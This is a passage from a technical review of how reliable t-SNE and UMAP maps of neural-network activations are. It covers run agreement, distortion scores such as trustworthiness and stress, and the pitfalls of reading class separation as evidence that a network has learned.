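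Nylund and colleagues' remedy is to plot each dot at its median position over all the aligned runs. On the circles, this revealed the real clusters. Across the 31 datasets, median maps scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures. They also state that a median position always comes from at least one of the runs, but this need not be true if the median is taken separately for each coordinate. For example, positions of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) would give a median of (1, 1), where no run put the dot.

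A median map also hides disagreement between runs. If a dot lands in the left group in 501 runs and in the right group in 499, the median map places it on the left without showing that the runs were almost evenly split. Nylund and colleagues therefore colour each dot by how much it moves between runs. In another design, they draw an ellipse around each dot's average position to show the spread. If a dot alternates between two groups, however, the ellipse may be centred in the gap between them, where the dot never lands. Plotting several whole maps side by side would show the alternation, but single dots are hard to follow this way in a large dataset.

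### What agreement between runs can and cannot show

If a feature appears in some random runs but not others, a single map isn't reliable evidence for it. But even when a feature appears in every run, that is weaker evidence than it appears, because several things other than the data can make runs similar.

Maps from different runs can agree because they share a starting layout. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026), which adapts t-SNE for cell data collected in several batches, compared four kinds of start with three random seeds each. PCA, spectral and optimal-transport starts each reproduced their own layout across all three seeds. With random starts, the main clusters could still be recognised by their cell types, but their relative positions varied. A researcher who used only PCA starts would have concluded that these positions were reliable.

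*A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) reports that DREAMS, a relative of t-SNE, returns the same map on every run, and so does Sammon mapping when it starts from PCA.

Runs can also agree because they all fit the same noise. Nylund and colleagues drew points from a single round Gaussian in three dimensions and mapped them 1,000 times with UMAP. The median map was almost identical to the map from a single run, yet both showed dense and sparse patches that the Gaussian does not have. A random sample always contains a few accidental clumps and holes, and every run used the same sample. The runs may also have shared UMAP's default spectral initialization.

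Changing the data slightly can remove false patterns that persist when the run is repeated. When Nylund and colleagues added 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run and took the median across runs, the false patterns weakened, while the quality scores changed little on average. More noise damaged the neighbourhoods. For activations, a new set of sentences from the same source is a stricter test, because it doesn't contain the same accidental clumps.

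Maps from independent random starts can agree and still be poor. Wang and colleagues report that UMAP's bad results from random starts were consistent across runs. On Kobak and Linderman's circle, the informative start produced the correct shape but the random one did not, so relying on the most common result among random runs could easily have meant rejecting the correct shape.

If six independent runs all show a certain gap, the gap could still be missing from up to 39% of all possible runs, at the 95% confidence level. This limit falls to 26% if ten runs all show the gap, and to 5% if 59 do.

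The maps of GPT-2 and LLaMa from ICLR Blogposts include six UMAP runs on LLaMa. If all six used UMAP's default starting layout, they were not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence of the split than the matching split in the PCA maps.

The stray dots in the LLaMa maps remain unexplained. The authors ruled out vectors of almost zero length, whose directions would be unreliable, since the shortest vector had a length of 0.87 and the median was 5.73. But they examined the strays in only one run and did not know whether another would produce the same ones. Counting how often each input strays over several dozen random starts would help settle this. The cause is probably something about the vectors if the same few inputs stray nearly every time, and more likely the optimiser if the strays change from run to run.

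### Maps of successive layers

Researchers often want to see how a network's representation changes between layers or between checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). Maps made separately are hard to compare because a group may appear on the left in one and on the right in the next for reasons unrelated to the network.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained small image classifiers and mapped the activations of each layer for 9,984 test images. They made a UMAP map of the images themselves and used it as the starting layout for every layer. They then aligned each layer's map with that of the previous layer by Procrustes transformation. A reader can therefore follow a class of images through the network without having to find it again on every map.

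Alignment happens after optimisation, so it changes only the orientation, position and size of a map. It can still make a weak similarity look strong when there are few groups. A rotation or reflection can always bring three equally spaced groups into the same arrangement, however little the layers have in common. Four groups at the corners of a square have only three distinct arrangements, so two unrelated maps would match a third of the time.

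If every layer's map starts from the same layout of the original images, and the forces during optimisation are too weak to move whole groups past one another, each map will keep some of that arrangement even if the layer has lost it. Successive layers will then look more alike than they are. The same happens when each checkpoint's map starts from the finished map of the previous checkpoint, since groups may stay in place because the forces are too weak to move them, even though the network is still changing.

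This could affect one of Meyes and colleagues' conclusions. In their network for Japanese characters, two classes were still split into separate clusters at the output layer, which they took to mean that the layer can represent more distinct classes than the ten labelled ones. They may be right, since a character can have several written forms. But if the starting map of the raw images already split those classes, the optimiser may have failed to bring the halves together. Mapping the output layer from its own spectral start, or counting neighbour links between the halves in the full space, would help distinguish the two explanations.

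Researchers can also measure how much similarity the shared start creates by mapping an untrained network's activations for the same images from the same starting layout. If this map resembles the trained network's map as much as the maps of two trained layers resemble each other, the resemblance between the trained layers is not evidence of what training preserved. Researchers could also randomly shuffle the starting positions among the images and run the map again. Only groups that return to the same arrangement were placed there by the activations rather than the starting layout.

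To find out how much two layers differ, it is better to compare them without a map. For each input, a researcher can find the 15 nearest neighbours in the full space of each layer and calculate the share that appears in both lists. This requires no starting layout or alignment, and it works even if the layers have different numbers of units. Aligned maps can then help show which inputs changed neighbours.

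## Scores for distortion and what they miss

Comparing a point's nearest neighbours in the full space with its nearest neighbours in the map can also show how well the map matches its own data. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Other scores account for how bad each error is, or compare distances instead of neighbours.

### False neighbours and missing neighbours

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are pairs of points that are close on the map but not in the full space. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are pairs that are close in the full space but not on the map.

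Suppose there are *n* points, and we look at the *k* nearest neighbours of each. Let r(*i*, *j*) be the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i* in the full space, so that the nearest has rank 1. Then

trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] · Σ (r(*i*, *j*) − *k*).

The sum covers every case where *j* is among the *k* nearest dots to *i* but not among its *k* nearest vectors. Continuity uses the same formula, except that its sum covers cases where *j* is among the *k* nearest vectors but not the *k* nearest dots, and r is the rank on the map. If *k* is less than half of *n*, the factor in front makes the worst possible score 0 and the best 1.

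With six points and one neighbour each, the factor is 2/(6 × 8) = 1/24. Suppose five points have the right neighbour on the map, but the sixth point's nearest neighbour on the map is only its fifth-nearest in the full space. The penalty is 5 − 1 = 4, so trustworthiness is 1 − 4/24, or about 0.83. If the sixth point's true neighbour is its second-nearest on the map, the continuity penalty is only 1, and continuity is about 0.96. Each point has the same number of neighbours on the map as in the full space, so every false neighbour comes with a missing one, and the two scores differ only in how far off the ranks are.

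The two scores differ more when a map misplaces whole groups. Suppose two groups of 500 vectors are far apart in the full space, but the map lays one on top of the other. With *k* = 10, about half of each point's neighbours on the map come from the wrong group and rank around 750th by distance in the full space. Trustworthiness falls to about 0.62. Continuity stays near 0.997 because each point's true neighbours are still close by, with points from the other group in between. If the map instead splits a single group of 1,000 at random into two distant clumps, continuity falls to about 0.62 and trustworthiness stays near 0.997.

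A map can have a high trustworthiness score even if it gets every nearest neighbour wrong. With a thousand points and *k* = 10, a random layout scores about 0.50, not 0. Suppose that the ten dots nearest each point are all false neighbours, but that they rank 30th on average in the full space. They are then an average of 20 ranks past the cutoff of 10, and trustworthiness is 1 − 40/1,969, or 0.98. Such a map puts every point in roughly the right area, but the share of neighbours kept is zero. Anyone using a map to find the most similar sentences therefore needs that measure as well.

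*Why Can't I See My Clusters* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that existing scores also do not explain why expected clusters are missing from a map. One possible cause is that some vectors belong to several groups. The word "jaguar" is close to both big cats and car makers, but its dot can sit beside only one of them. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) gives an example from a network that reads house numbers. The network mistook an image of a 1 for a 7, and a UMAP map placed the image only among the sevens, although its vector was also close to the ones. Trustworthiness and continuity may fall for such a point, but they cannot distinguish this problem from a failure of the optimiser. To address it, van der Hoorn and colleagues draw a copy of the point in each of its groups.

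### Comparing all the distances

A Shepard diagram is a scatter plot with one mark for each pair of points. The horizontal position is the pair's distance in the full space, and the vertical position is its distance on the map. On a perfect map, all the marks lie on a straight line through the origin. Marks at the lower right are distant pairs that appear close together on the map, and marks at the upper left are close pairs that appear far apart. A thousand inputs give 499,500 marks, so plotting a random sample of pairs is usually clearer.

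The Shepard goodness score summarises the diagram as a rank correlation, which measures how well the ranking of all pairs of points by distance in the full space agrees with their ranking by distance on the map. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with measurements of wines, where an MDS map scored 0.36 and a random layout scored 0.001.

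For activations, rank correlation is safer than ordinary correlation because a few very long vectors hardly affect it. In the earlier example of 999 vectors of length 10 and one of length 1,000, suppose a map correctly places the long vector far from the others but scatters the rest at random. The rank correlation between the original distances and those on the map is about 0.01, but the ordinary correlation is about 0.99 because the pairs that include the long vector account for nearly all the variation in distance.

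Rank correlation, trustworthiness and continuity cannot detect an exaggerated gap between groups, because all three scores depend only on the order of distances. Bergam and colleagues' impostors keep that order, so a t-SNE map gets the same three scores whether it depicts strongly separated groups or an impostor.

A stress score can distinguish the original data from data with a constant added to every squared distance. For example, two points from one group and one from another might be separated by distances of 1, 2 and 2, which a map can draw exactly. Adding 96 to each squared distance, as before, changes the true distances to 9.85, 10 and 10, but the map still shows one side half as long as the others. Even when the map is enlarged to fit the new distances as closely as possible, its normalised stress is 0.07, compared with 0 for the original data.

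### When the size of the map changes the score

Normalised stress adds up the squared errors in all the distances and divides by the sum of the squared true distances:

normalised stress = Σ (*d\** − *d*)² / Σ *d\**².

Sammon's formula weights each pair of points separately. Some papers take the square root of normalised stress, which changes the values but not the ranking of maps.

Stress depends on the size of the map, which is arbitrary for most methods. Suppose three points have true distances of 3, 4 and 5. A map that copies the triangle exactly but at a tenth of the size has distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Its squared errors sum to 40.5, and dividing by 50, the sum of the squared true distances, gives a stress of 0.81. An equilateral triangle with sides of 4 has errors of 1, 0 and 1, and a stress of 0.04. The exact copy's stress is about twenty times as high, even though it has the right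 shape and the equilateral triangle doesn't. At ten times the original size, an exact copy would have a stress of 81, while a map with all its dots on one spot would have a stress of 1.

Smelser and colleagues' solution is to rescale each map before scoring it. The best factor is

α = Σ *d\*d* / Σ *d*².

(Their paper mistakenly prints the true distances in the denominator, which would shrink the small copy further instead of enlarging it.) The factor is 10 for the small copy and 1 for the equilateral triangle, so the scores become 0 and 0.04. They call the result scale-normalised stress.

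Changing the size of maps can change which method scores best. Smelser and colleagues made maps of 24 datasets, with ten runs for each method that involves randomness. At the default sizes, a random layout never had lower normalised stress than MDS. When they enlarged every map tenfold, the random layout beat MDS in about 80% of cases. With scale-normalised stress, it never did. They also rescored the maps from a large survey of methods on 16 datasets. Normalised stress ranked t-SNE last of five methods 80% of the time, while scale-normalised stress ranked it second, behind MDS, 80% of the time. The two scores ranked the methods differently on every dataset. UMAP never ranked above t-SNE after rescaling, which contradicts the common belief that UMAP preserves distances better.

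Even after rescaling, it is unclear what counts as a low stress. For a large set of equidistant points, the best filled disc has a stress of 0.180, and dots scattered at random in a square have a stress of 0.184. If the distances between activation vectors vary little, a stress of 0.17 may therefore be hardly better than chance. A simple comparison is to shuffle which dot belongs to which vector and score the map again. The real map should have a much lower stress than the shuffled ones.

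The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which t-SNE minimises, has the same fault when researchers use it to score finished maps. Enlarging a map reduces the similarity of two dots, 1/(1 + *d*²), by a factor that depends on the distance *d* between them. Pairs at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 have almost equal similarities. If the map is made ten times larger, the closer pair's similarity becomes 2.5 times the other's, and if it is made a hundred times larger, about 4 times.

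Smelser and colleagues expected t-SNE to score best, MDS second and a random layout worst. The divergence gave this order in 92% of runs at the default size, but in only 68% after they enlarged the maps tenfold. When they first searched for the best size of each map, it gave the expected order in 97% of runs. The other 3% were all on one small penguin dataset, where t-SNE and MDS had nearly the same score. The divergence changes less with size than stress does, because it levels off as the map grows. They still advise against using it to compare methods that define similarity differently. It also can't be used to compare t-SNE maps made at different perplexities, since these have different target similarities.

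### Where the map jumps

All these scores treat a map as a fixed set of dots. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) ask where a slightly different vector would have landed. They freeze the existing dots, add one new vector, and place it where its own part of the t-SNE or UMAP objective is smallest. Doing this for every possible vector turns the map into a function from the full space to the plane. Sammon mapping can place a new dot in a similar way.

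The function is discontinuous wherever a tiny change in the vector makes the dot jump. (This is continuity in the ordinary mathematical sense, not the neighbour score of that name.) Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds and moved a new point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Its dot moved smoothly for most of the way, but jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way across. Near the halfway point, the objective has two separate minima, one in each cluster, and the midpoint between them is unstable. A vector that is an equal mix of two groups therefore looks like a clear member of one. Liu and colleagues call this overconfidence-inducing discontinuity.

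A second kind, fracture-inducing discontinuity, occurs when the perplexity is too low. The objective for a single dot then has many small minima scattered across the map. Dots get stuck in these minima and form many small clumps that do not exist in the data.

Each kind has its own diagnostic score, calculated separately for every dot:

- The perturbation score detects the first kind. It shifts the vector by a chosen length along each of the three main principal directions, forwards and backwards, and records the farthest that the dot moves.
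- The singularity score detects the second kind. It measures how sharply the objective curves around the dot in its flattest direction, and takes the reciprocal. If the curvature there is 0.01, the score is 100, and a tiny change in the vector can move the dot a long way.

Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on features from ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes, and made a t-SNE map at perplexity 100. Some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks or cars. In the full feature space, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so their placement was less certain than it appeared on the map.

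Within three selected clusters, the perturbation score separated textures from CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen texture scores higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, so guessing would give 0.5. Two standard methods for finding unusual data, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, reached 0.70 and 0.41. The score's correlation with the network's uncertainty about each image was 0.49 to 0.64. These are useful but moderate results from one network, and the lead over kernel PCA is small. Ranking the vectors by distance to their tenth-nearest neighbour would be another good comparison.

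The singularity score is more useful for choosing the perplexity. Its highest values fall quickly as perplexity rises and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near the point where they level off. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, while one version of an earlier diagnostic, scDEED, gave 3, which left many false clumps. The singularity score is also faster to compute. It takes 16 seconds for 5,000 images on a laptop, while an exact perturbation score takes 35 seconds per point, or about two days for all 5,000. Shortcuts reduce this to about half a second per point, partly by checking only points at the edges of clusters.

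Both scores assume that changing one vector hardly moves the other dots. Liu and colleagues added single points to several datasets and found that the rest of the map moved by about 3% to 7% of its overall size. But they started each rerun from the original map, which keeps the dots near their old positions. The assumption can fail for vectors that are near neighbours of almost all the others, such as the central point that broke up Bergam and colleagues' two clusters. Neither score detects errors caused by a poor starting layout, such as whole groups in the wrong places.

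### Changing the data

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, change the data slightly, make a new map each time, and score every map against the data that produced it. They use three kinds of change:

1. Draw a new sample from the existing points, with repeats allowed.
2. Add copies of the most unusual points.
3. Add random noise to every value, scaled to the range of the data.

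The study increased the strength of each kind of alteration step by step and plotted how the scores responded. It used five datasets of images, text and cells, none of them network activations, with ten altered versions at each strength. t-SNE usually scored higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity, but its maps could still change a lot. On cells from a developing worm, noise at 2% of the data's range made separate developmental paths spread into one another near the centre of the t-SNE map. On human blood cells, adding copies of outliers equal to 2% of the data changed the shape of a cluster that contained several cell types.

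In the PCA map of the worm cells, adding 1% of copied outliers hid all but one of the several paths that had been visible. Copying outliers improved MDS scores, probably because the copies gave sparse parts of the data more weight in the total error.

Hasan and colleagues found that averaging over all points could hide local effects, so they also report the scores of the points that vary most. At 10% copied outliers, the average continuity of these points in the PCA maps fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

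The score can stay steady while the map changes, because the framework never compares one map with another. It also has no threshold for how much change is too much. Before using it on activations, a researcher should remove tokens with massive values, which would stretch the range of the data and make the noise far too strong for the other vectors.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about which scores matter most. They often use t-SNE or UMAP to map individual cells based on the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that reducing so many dimensions to two inevitably causes severe distortion, and that the maps are counterproductive for exploring such data. They compared these maps to ones that force the cells into the shape of an elephant, and recommended methods that target a specific hypothesis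 instead.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this verdict rested on inadequate and limited measures of quality. They accepted that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances in the full space. But they measured how well the maps preserve neighbours and classes, such as cell types, and concluded that the maps can still provide relevant biological information.

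The choice of measure matters here for the same reason it matters when comparing two runs. Suppose four small groups of 250 points, A, B, C and D, are evenly spaced along a line in that order. One map keeps every group intact but puts the groups in the order C, A, D, B. Another keeps the groups in the correct order but randomly shuffles the points within each group.

| Measure | Groups in the wrong order | Points shuffled within groups |
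|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances | 0.2 | Nearly 1 |
| Share of 15 nearest neighbours kept | 100% | 6% |
| Share of map neighbours from the right group | 100% | 100% |

The second map scores much better on the first measure, the first map scores much better on the second measure, and the third measure does not distinguish them. All three measures are valid, but they measure different things, so if a study reports only one, that choice largely determines its conclusion.

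The two sides therefore disagree less about the maps than about their purpose. A map that distorts nearly every long distance can still help a biologist find which cells resemble a given cell, but it cannot reliably show whether one cell type is closer to a second than to a third. The modest correlations that Kobak and Linderman found between map distances and original distances support Chari and Pachter on this point. But the elephant comparison goes too far if it implies that t-SNE maps are arbitrary in every respect, because a layout forced into a chosen shape could match t-SNE on distances while keeping far fewer of each cell's original neighbours.

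*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still describes nonlinear embedding methods as controversial, partly because they can suggest developmental paths that do not exist.

### Good scores on bad maps

Even a well-chosen score can be high for a useless map. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, built such maps on purpose. They started from a t-SNE map and trained a neural network to predict each dot's score from its vector and its position. They then trained a second network to place the dots where the predicted scores were high. For the first ten passes through the data, they also trained the second network to imitate the t-SNE map, then dropped that requirement.

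On a dataset of human activities, the resulting maps were plainly bad, with most dots collapsed towards a corner and the classes mixed together. The map that targeted trustworthiness lost only 0.02 on that score, and the one that targeted continuity lost only 0.01. A reader would probably reject these maps on sight, so Machado and colleagues also reshaped them to contain the kinds of pattern people expect in a good map, while keeping the scores high.

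They conclude that a map needs good scores to be trusted, but that good scores do not show that its visible patterns come from the data. Ordinary maps are not designed to fool a score, so the experiment does not show how often high scores mislead in practice. But Hasan and colleagues found a milder case in ordinary maps of the worm cells. MDS scored better than PCA on most measures, although several known developmental paths were easier to see on the PCA map.

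Some scores are harder to fool than others. The Jaccard score compares a point's nearest neighbours in the data with those in the map, dividing the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either, so a near miss counts as a complete miss. *What is a good projection* (Telea, 2025) reports a trustworthiness of 0.99 and a Jaccard score of 0.37 for a t-SNE map of the activity data, and 0.98 and 0.13 for a fooled map. The share of neighbours kept falls from roughly 54% to 23%, but trustworthiness barely changes. Telea suggests grouping scores that tend to rise and fall together and reporting one from each group, because closely related scores add little evidence.

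Trustworthiness and continuity are also averages over all the points, so a small group can be completely misplaced without much effect on either score. Suppose a map of a thousand sentences scatters a group of 20 among the dots of an unrelated topic, and their new neighbours are only about the 500th nearest to them in the full space. The 20 dots have an average trustworthiness of about 0.50, no better than chance. But if everything else is right, the whole map still scores about 0.98, even counting the errors the 20 cause for the dots around them. If those 20 sentences are the ones the researcher cares about, the overall score is useless. Colouring each dot by its own score would reveal the problem.

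Scoring each dot by its nearest neighbours would not reveal a group that has moved as a block. If the group's 20 dots stay together but sit beside the wrong topic, each dot's ten nearest neighbours can all be correct, and every dot scores close to 1. Distance scores hardly change either, because only about 4% of all pairs link the group to the rest. To check a group's position, a researcher can calculate its average distance to every other group in the full space and see whether the nearest group there is also the nearest on the map.

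## Reading class separation as evidence of learning

Even a map with good scores can lead to a wrong conclusion about the network. Researchers often colour each dot by the class of its input, such as the digit in a photograph, and judge from the colours how well the network has learned the classes. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Training makes a network respond similarly to inputs of the same class, so their vectors form groups in the full space.
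2. A nonlinear map shows these groups as separate clumps.
3. Separate clumps of one colour therefore show that the network has learned the classes, and mixed colours show that it has not.

*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) argues that a network trained to predict classes tends to cluster inputs of the same class, and that early layers capture features that several classes share while deeper layers form distinct clusters that closely match the labels. Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles in their appendix that use t-SNE or UMAP maps of a network's learned representation to verify that the network extracts the right features.

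### A classifier does not need clumps

The last layer of a typical classifier computes one weighted sum of the activations for each class, and the class with the largest sum is the prediction. This works if flat boundaries separate the classes in the full activation space. It can work even when there is no gap between the classes and some vectors' nearest neighbours belong to a different class.

Suppose two classes form the two Gaussian clouds in 768 dimensions described earlier, but with centres 4 standard deviations apart instead of 8. A flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies about 98% of the vectors correctly. But distances within and between the classes are almost equal. In a sample of a thousand vectors, only about two-thirds of a vector's six nearest neighbours belong to its own class, compared with half by chance. t-SNE and UMAP maps would therefore probably mix the classes,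 even though the network could classify almost perfectly.

Clumps that match the labels are better evidence, because neither method uses the labels. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters or split a single cloud, but the pieces will match the labels only if neighbours in the full space tend to share a label. However, the match does not show that training produced this arrangement or that the network relies on it.

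### Rauber and colleagues' maps

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues made the strongest early case for reading class separation in maps as evidence of learning. They used three sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). On each set they trained a multilayer perceptron, with four hidden layers of 1,000 units, and a convolutional network, with four convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. They then made t-SNE maps of the activations, mostly those of the last hidden layer, for 2,000 test images.

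Rauber and colleagues used the neighbourhood hit to measure how well the colours separated. For each dot, this is the share of its *k* nearest dots on the map that have the same class, and the score is the average over all dots. They set *k* to 6, so a dot with four neighbours of its own class scores 0.67. A random layout scores roughly the sum of the squared class shares, which is 0.10 for ten equal classes but 0.82 if one of two classes makes up 90% of the data. *MAPLE* (2026), which presents a new mapping method, still uses the score and reports 0.922 for its own map of MNIST and 0.911 for UMAP's.

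| Vectors mapped | Neighbourhood hit | Network's accuracy on all test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | 89.1% | – |
| MNIST, perceptron before training | 83.8% | – |
| MNIST, perceptron after training | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| SVHN, perceptron before training | 20.9% | – |
| SVHN, perceptron after training, first hidden layer | 52.8% | 77.4% |
| SVHN, perceptron after training | 67.0% | 77.4% |
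| SVHN, convolutional network after training | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network after training | 53.4% | 79.2% |

On the house numbers, the maps support the argument. The hit rises with training and from the first hidden layer to the last, and it is higher for the more accurate network. The agreement is weaker across collections. The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate than the house-number perceptron, but its hit was almost 14 points lower, so a reader who compared only the two maps would have picked the wrong network as the better one.

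Training improved the separation of the handwritten digits, but most of the separation in the final map was there before the network had learned anything. Rauber and colleagues had expected a map of the untrained perceptron to separate the digits much less well than a map of the raw images, but the two looked similar. Images of the same digit already resemble each other pixel by pixel, and layers with random weights tend to keep similar inputs similar. The hit of 67% on the house numbers is much better evidence of learning than the 98% on MNIST, because it was 21% before training.

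Rauber and colleagues' most convincing result came from an unexpected pattern in the house-number maps, where each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on a light background and one of light digits on a dark background. They reasoned that this difference was irrelevant to the task and that removing it should help, so they blurred the images slightly, converted them to greyscale edge images and retrained the networks. The perceptron's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, or 1,030 test images, and the convolutional network's by 0.65 points, or 169 images. The new maps no longer showed two clusters per digit. The hypothesis came from the map, but the gain in test accuracy supported it independently. It may still explain only part of the gain, because edge images also lack colour and other differences in lighting, and earlier work had found that similar preprocessing sometimes helps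 on these images.

Rauber and colleagues also found that dots surrounded by another colour were often images that the network misclassified. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the mapped house-number training images, and one of those was mislabelled. But a stray colour alone does not establish a mistake. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) notes that when an input's label differs from that of most of its neighbours, this mismatch is not enough to decide which class is correct, since an ambiguous input can have more than one valid label. The network also correctly classified two 7s that lay among the 1s on the training map. Rauber and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of overfitting, but a boundary that runs between close neighbours would look the same.

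They argued that clear separation in such maps implies an easy classification task, but that poor separation does not imply a difficult one. The CIFAR-10 map supports the second claim. The first is also reasonable, but MNIST shows that a task can be easy without the network having learned it.

The networks are also old and small. The paper appeared in January 2017, and its CIFAR-10 network reached 79% accuracy, when the best published result it cites was 92%. All the networks were trained on the same labels that coloured the maps. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which does not directly reward grouping sentences by topic, so the first step of the argument needs separate evidence for language models.

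### Guessing accuracy from a map

Draganov and Dohn gave a counterexample to the argument. They trained VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, on MNIST with a low learning rate and mapped its last convolutional layer during training. They arranged the maps in four columns, each with a UMAP map above a t-SNE map. The network was more than 90% accurate in three columns and about 70% accurate in the other. Colleagues in their department picked out the weak one about half the time, though it should have been obvious if the colours were a reliable sign of how well a network had learned.

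This was an informal test. Draganov and Dohn do not say how many colleagues took part, what instructions they received or how the 45 articles were selected. Someone guessing among four columns would be right a quarter of the time, so the maps may have helped somewhat. If ten people took part and five were right, ten people guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If twenty took part and ten were right, the chance would be about 1.4%. Everyone also judged the same four columns, so the result depends heavily on one training run.

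MNIST makes the task especially hard. Even Rauber and colleagues' untrained perceptron had a hit of 84%, so almost any network's map of these digits will look good. VGG11 also has fully connected layers after the last convolutional one, and these can make its accuracy low even if the mapped layer separates the digits well. The test is good evidence against reading a network's accuracy from one map. It does not show that maps of harder data would be equally uninformative, and the results on house numbers suggest they would be more informative.

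### How colour leads the eye

Colour can make a reader see groups where the dots have no gaps. If a thousand dots are spread evenly over a disc, with the left half red and the right half blue, the plot seems to show two groups. Its neighbourhood hit is about 98%, as high as for the trained MNIST network. With every dot in grey, the same plot shows a single disc. The colours correctly show that the classes occupy different regions, but they don't show that the data fall into two clusters.

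Plotting the map in grey before colouring it by class separates these two claims, because any gap visible in grey does not depend on the labels. If a program then draws one class after another, the last colour covers the others wherever they overlap, and a mixed region can look as if it contains only one class. Drawing the dots in random order avoids this.

Aupetit's *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques* (2014) describes the pitfalls of judging a map by how well its visible groups match the class colours. This practice treats the labels as the correct answer, so maps that separate the colours better are rated higher. That is justified only if the classes are separate in the original high-dimensional space.

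### Classes need not be clusters

Classes often do not correspond to clusters, as Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Classes are not Clusters*. One class can consist of several clusters, like the dark and light versions of each house number, and several classes can share one cluster. Classes can also be separable with no empty space between them, like the halves of the disc. People usually assign the labels, and they may have known nothing about the features that the vectors record.

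Scores computed only from the coloured map, such as the neighbourhood hit or the silhouette score, penalise a map that correctly shows two overlapping classes and reward one that separates them. *MAPLE* acknowledges the problem and responds by using datasets with well-defined classes. This helps only in part, because a well-defined class can still form two clusters, as when the house-number networks split the 3s by background.

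Jeon and colleagues solve this by measuring the separation of each pair of classes twice, on a scale from 0 to 1, once in the full space and once on the map. Label-Trustworthiness is 1 minus the average loss of separation, and Label-Continuity is 1 minus the average gain. Suppose three pairs of classes have separations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 in the full space, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 on the map. The second pair loses 0.3, so Label-Trustworthiness is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. The third pair gains 0.6, so Label-Continuity is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The map's main fault is therefore that it makes the third pair look far more distinct than it is.

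In one experiment, Jeon and colleagues kept a map of six separate discs fixed while they moved the six corresponding balls in 100-dimensional space towards each other until they coincided. The silhouette score did not change because it depends only on the map. Trustworthiness and continuity, the two neighbour scores that don't use labels, both fell, so they did not reveal the type of error. Label-Continuity fell while Label-Trustworthiness stayed constant, which correctly showed that the map exaggerated the separation.

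One way to measure separation is to count the points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of the other. With this measure, Label-Continuity fell only just before the balls overlapped completely. The measure is insensitive by design, because Jeon and colleagues required that adding a constant to every distance should not change the score. It would therefore not detect the exaggeration in Bergam and colleagues' impostor data, where each point is still closest to the centre of its own group, even if only slightly.

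Measures based on centres also assume that classes are roughly round. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) gives an example with five nested spheres, each a separate class. The silhouette score was best for a UMAP map that turned the spheres into separate blobs. Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity were best for a random layout, because all five centres coincide. The paper proposes an index based on angles instead. It takes one point from one class and two from another, and measures the angle at the first point between the other two. The index is the average squared difference between the cosine of this angle in the full space and on the map. The map that did best on this index kept more of the nested arrangement, but it came from a method the team had built to optimise the same index.

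### Checking the neighbour graph before the layout

When expected groups are missing from a map, the cause may be the vectors, the neighbour graph or the layout. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters*, van der Hoorn and colleagues distinguish between these by scoring the graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any dots. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. If a point's links to its own class have a total weight of 3 and its links to other classes have a total weight of 1, its precision is 0.75. Recall measures how well a class holds together. The strict form is the share of the class that a point links to directly. The looser form also counts points that it can reach through other members of the class.

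Low precision means the classes are already mixed in the graph, so no layout based on it can be expected to separate them. High precision with low recall suggests a class will break into pieces. On Wattenberg and colleagues' three groups of 50 points, t-SNE's graph at perplexity 2 had perfect precision but very low recall, and the map showed many small clumps. At perplexity 5, precision and the looser recall were both 1. At perplexity 149, precision fell to 0.37.

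van der Hoorn and colleagues also examined 735 recordings of human activity with six labels. In UMAP's graph, one activity had 97% of its link weight within its own class, but two others were mixed together, and so were the remaining three. The data had about three groups instead of six, and the map was right not to show six. In another dataset, of brain fibres, a UMAP map showed one class split in two by another class. Its high recall indicated that the class was connected in the graph, so the split was an error of the layout, and a second run with the same settings did not show it.

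The looser form of recall can depend on a single link. Suppose a class of 100 points splits into two unlinked pieces of 60 and 40, and a point in the larger piece has links to 15 others in its class. The point's recall is 15/(15 + 40), or 0.27. Adding one link between the pieces, however weak, raises its recall to 1. High recall therefore shows that a class is connected, but not that it is compact.

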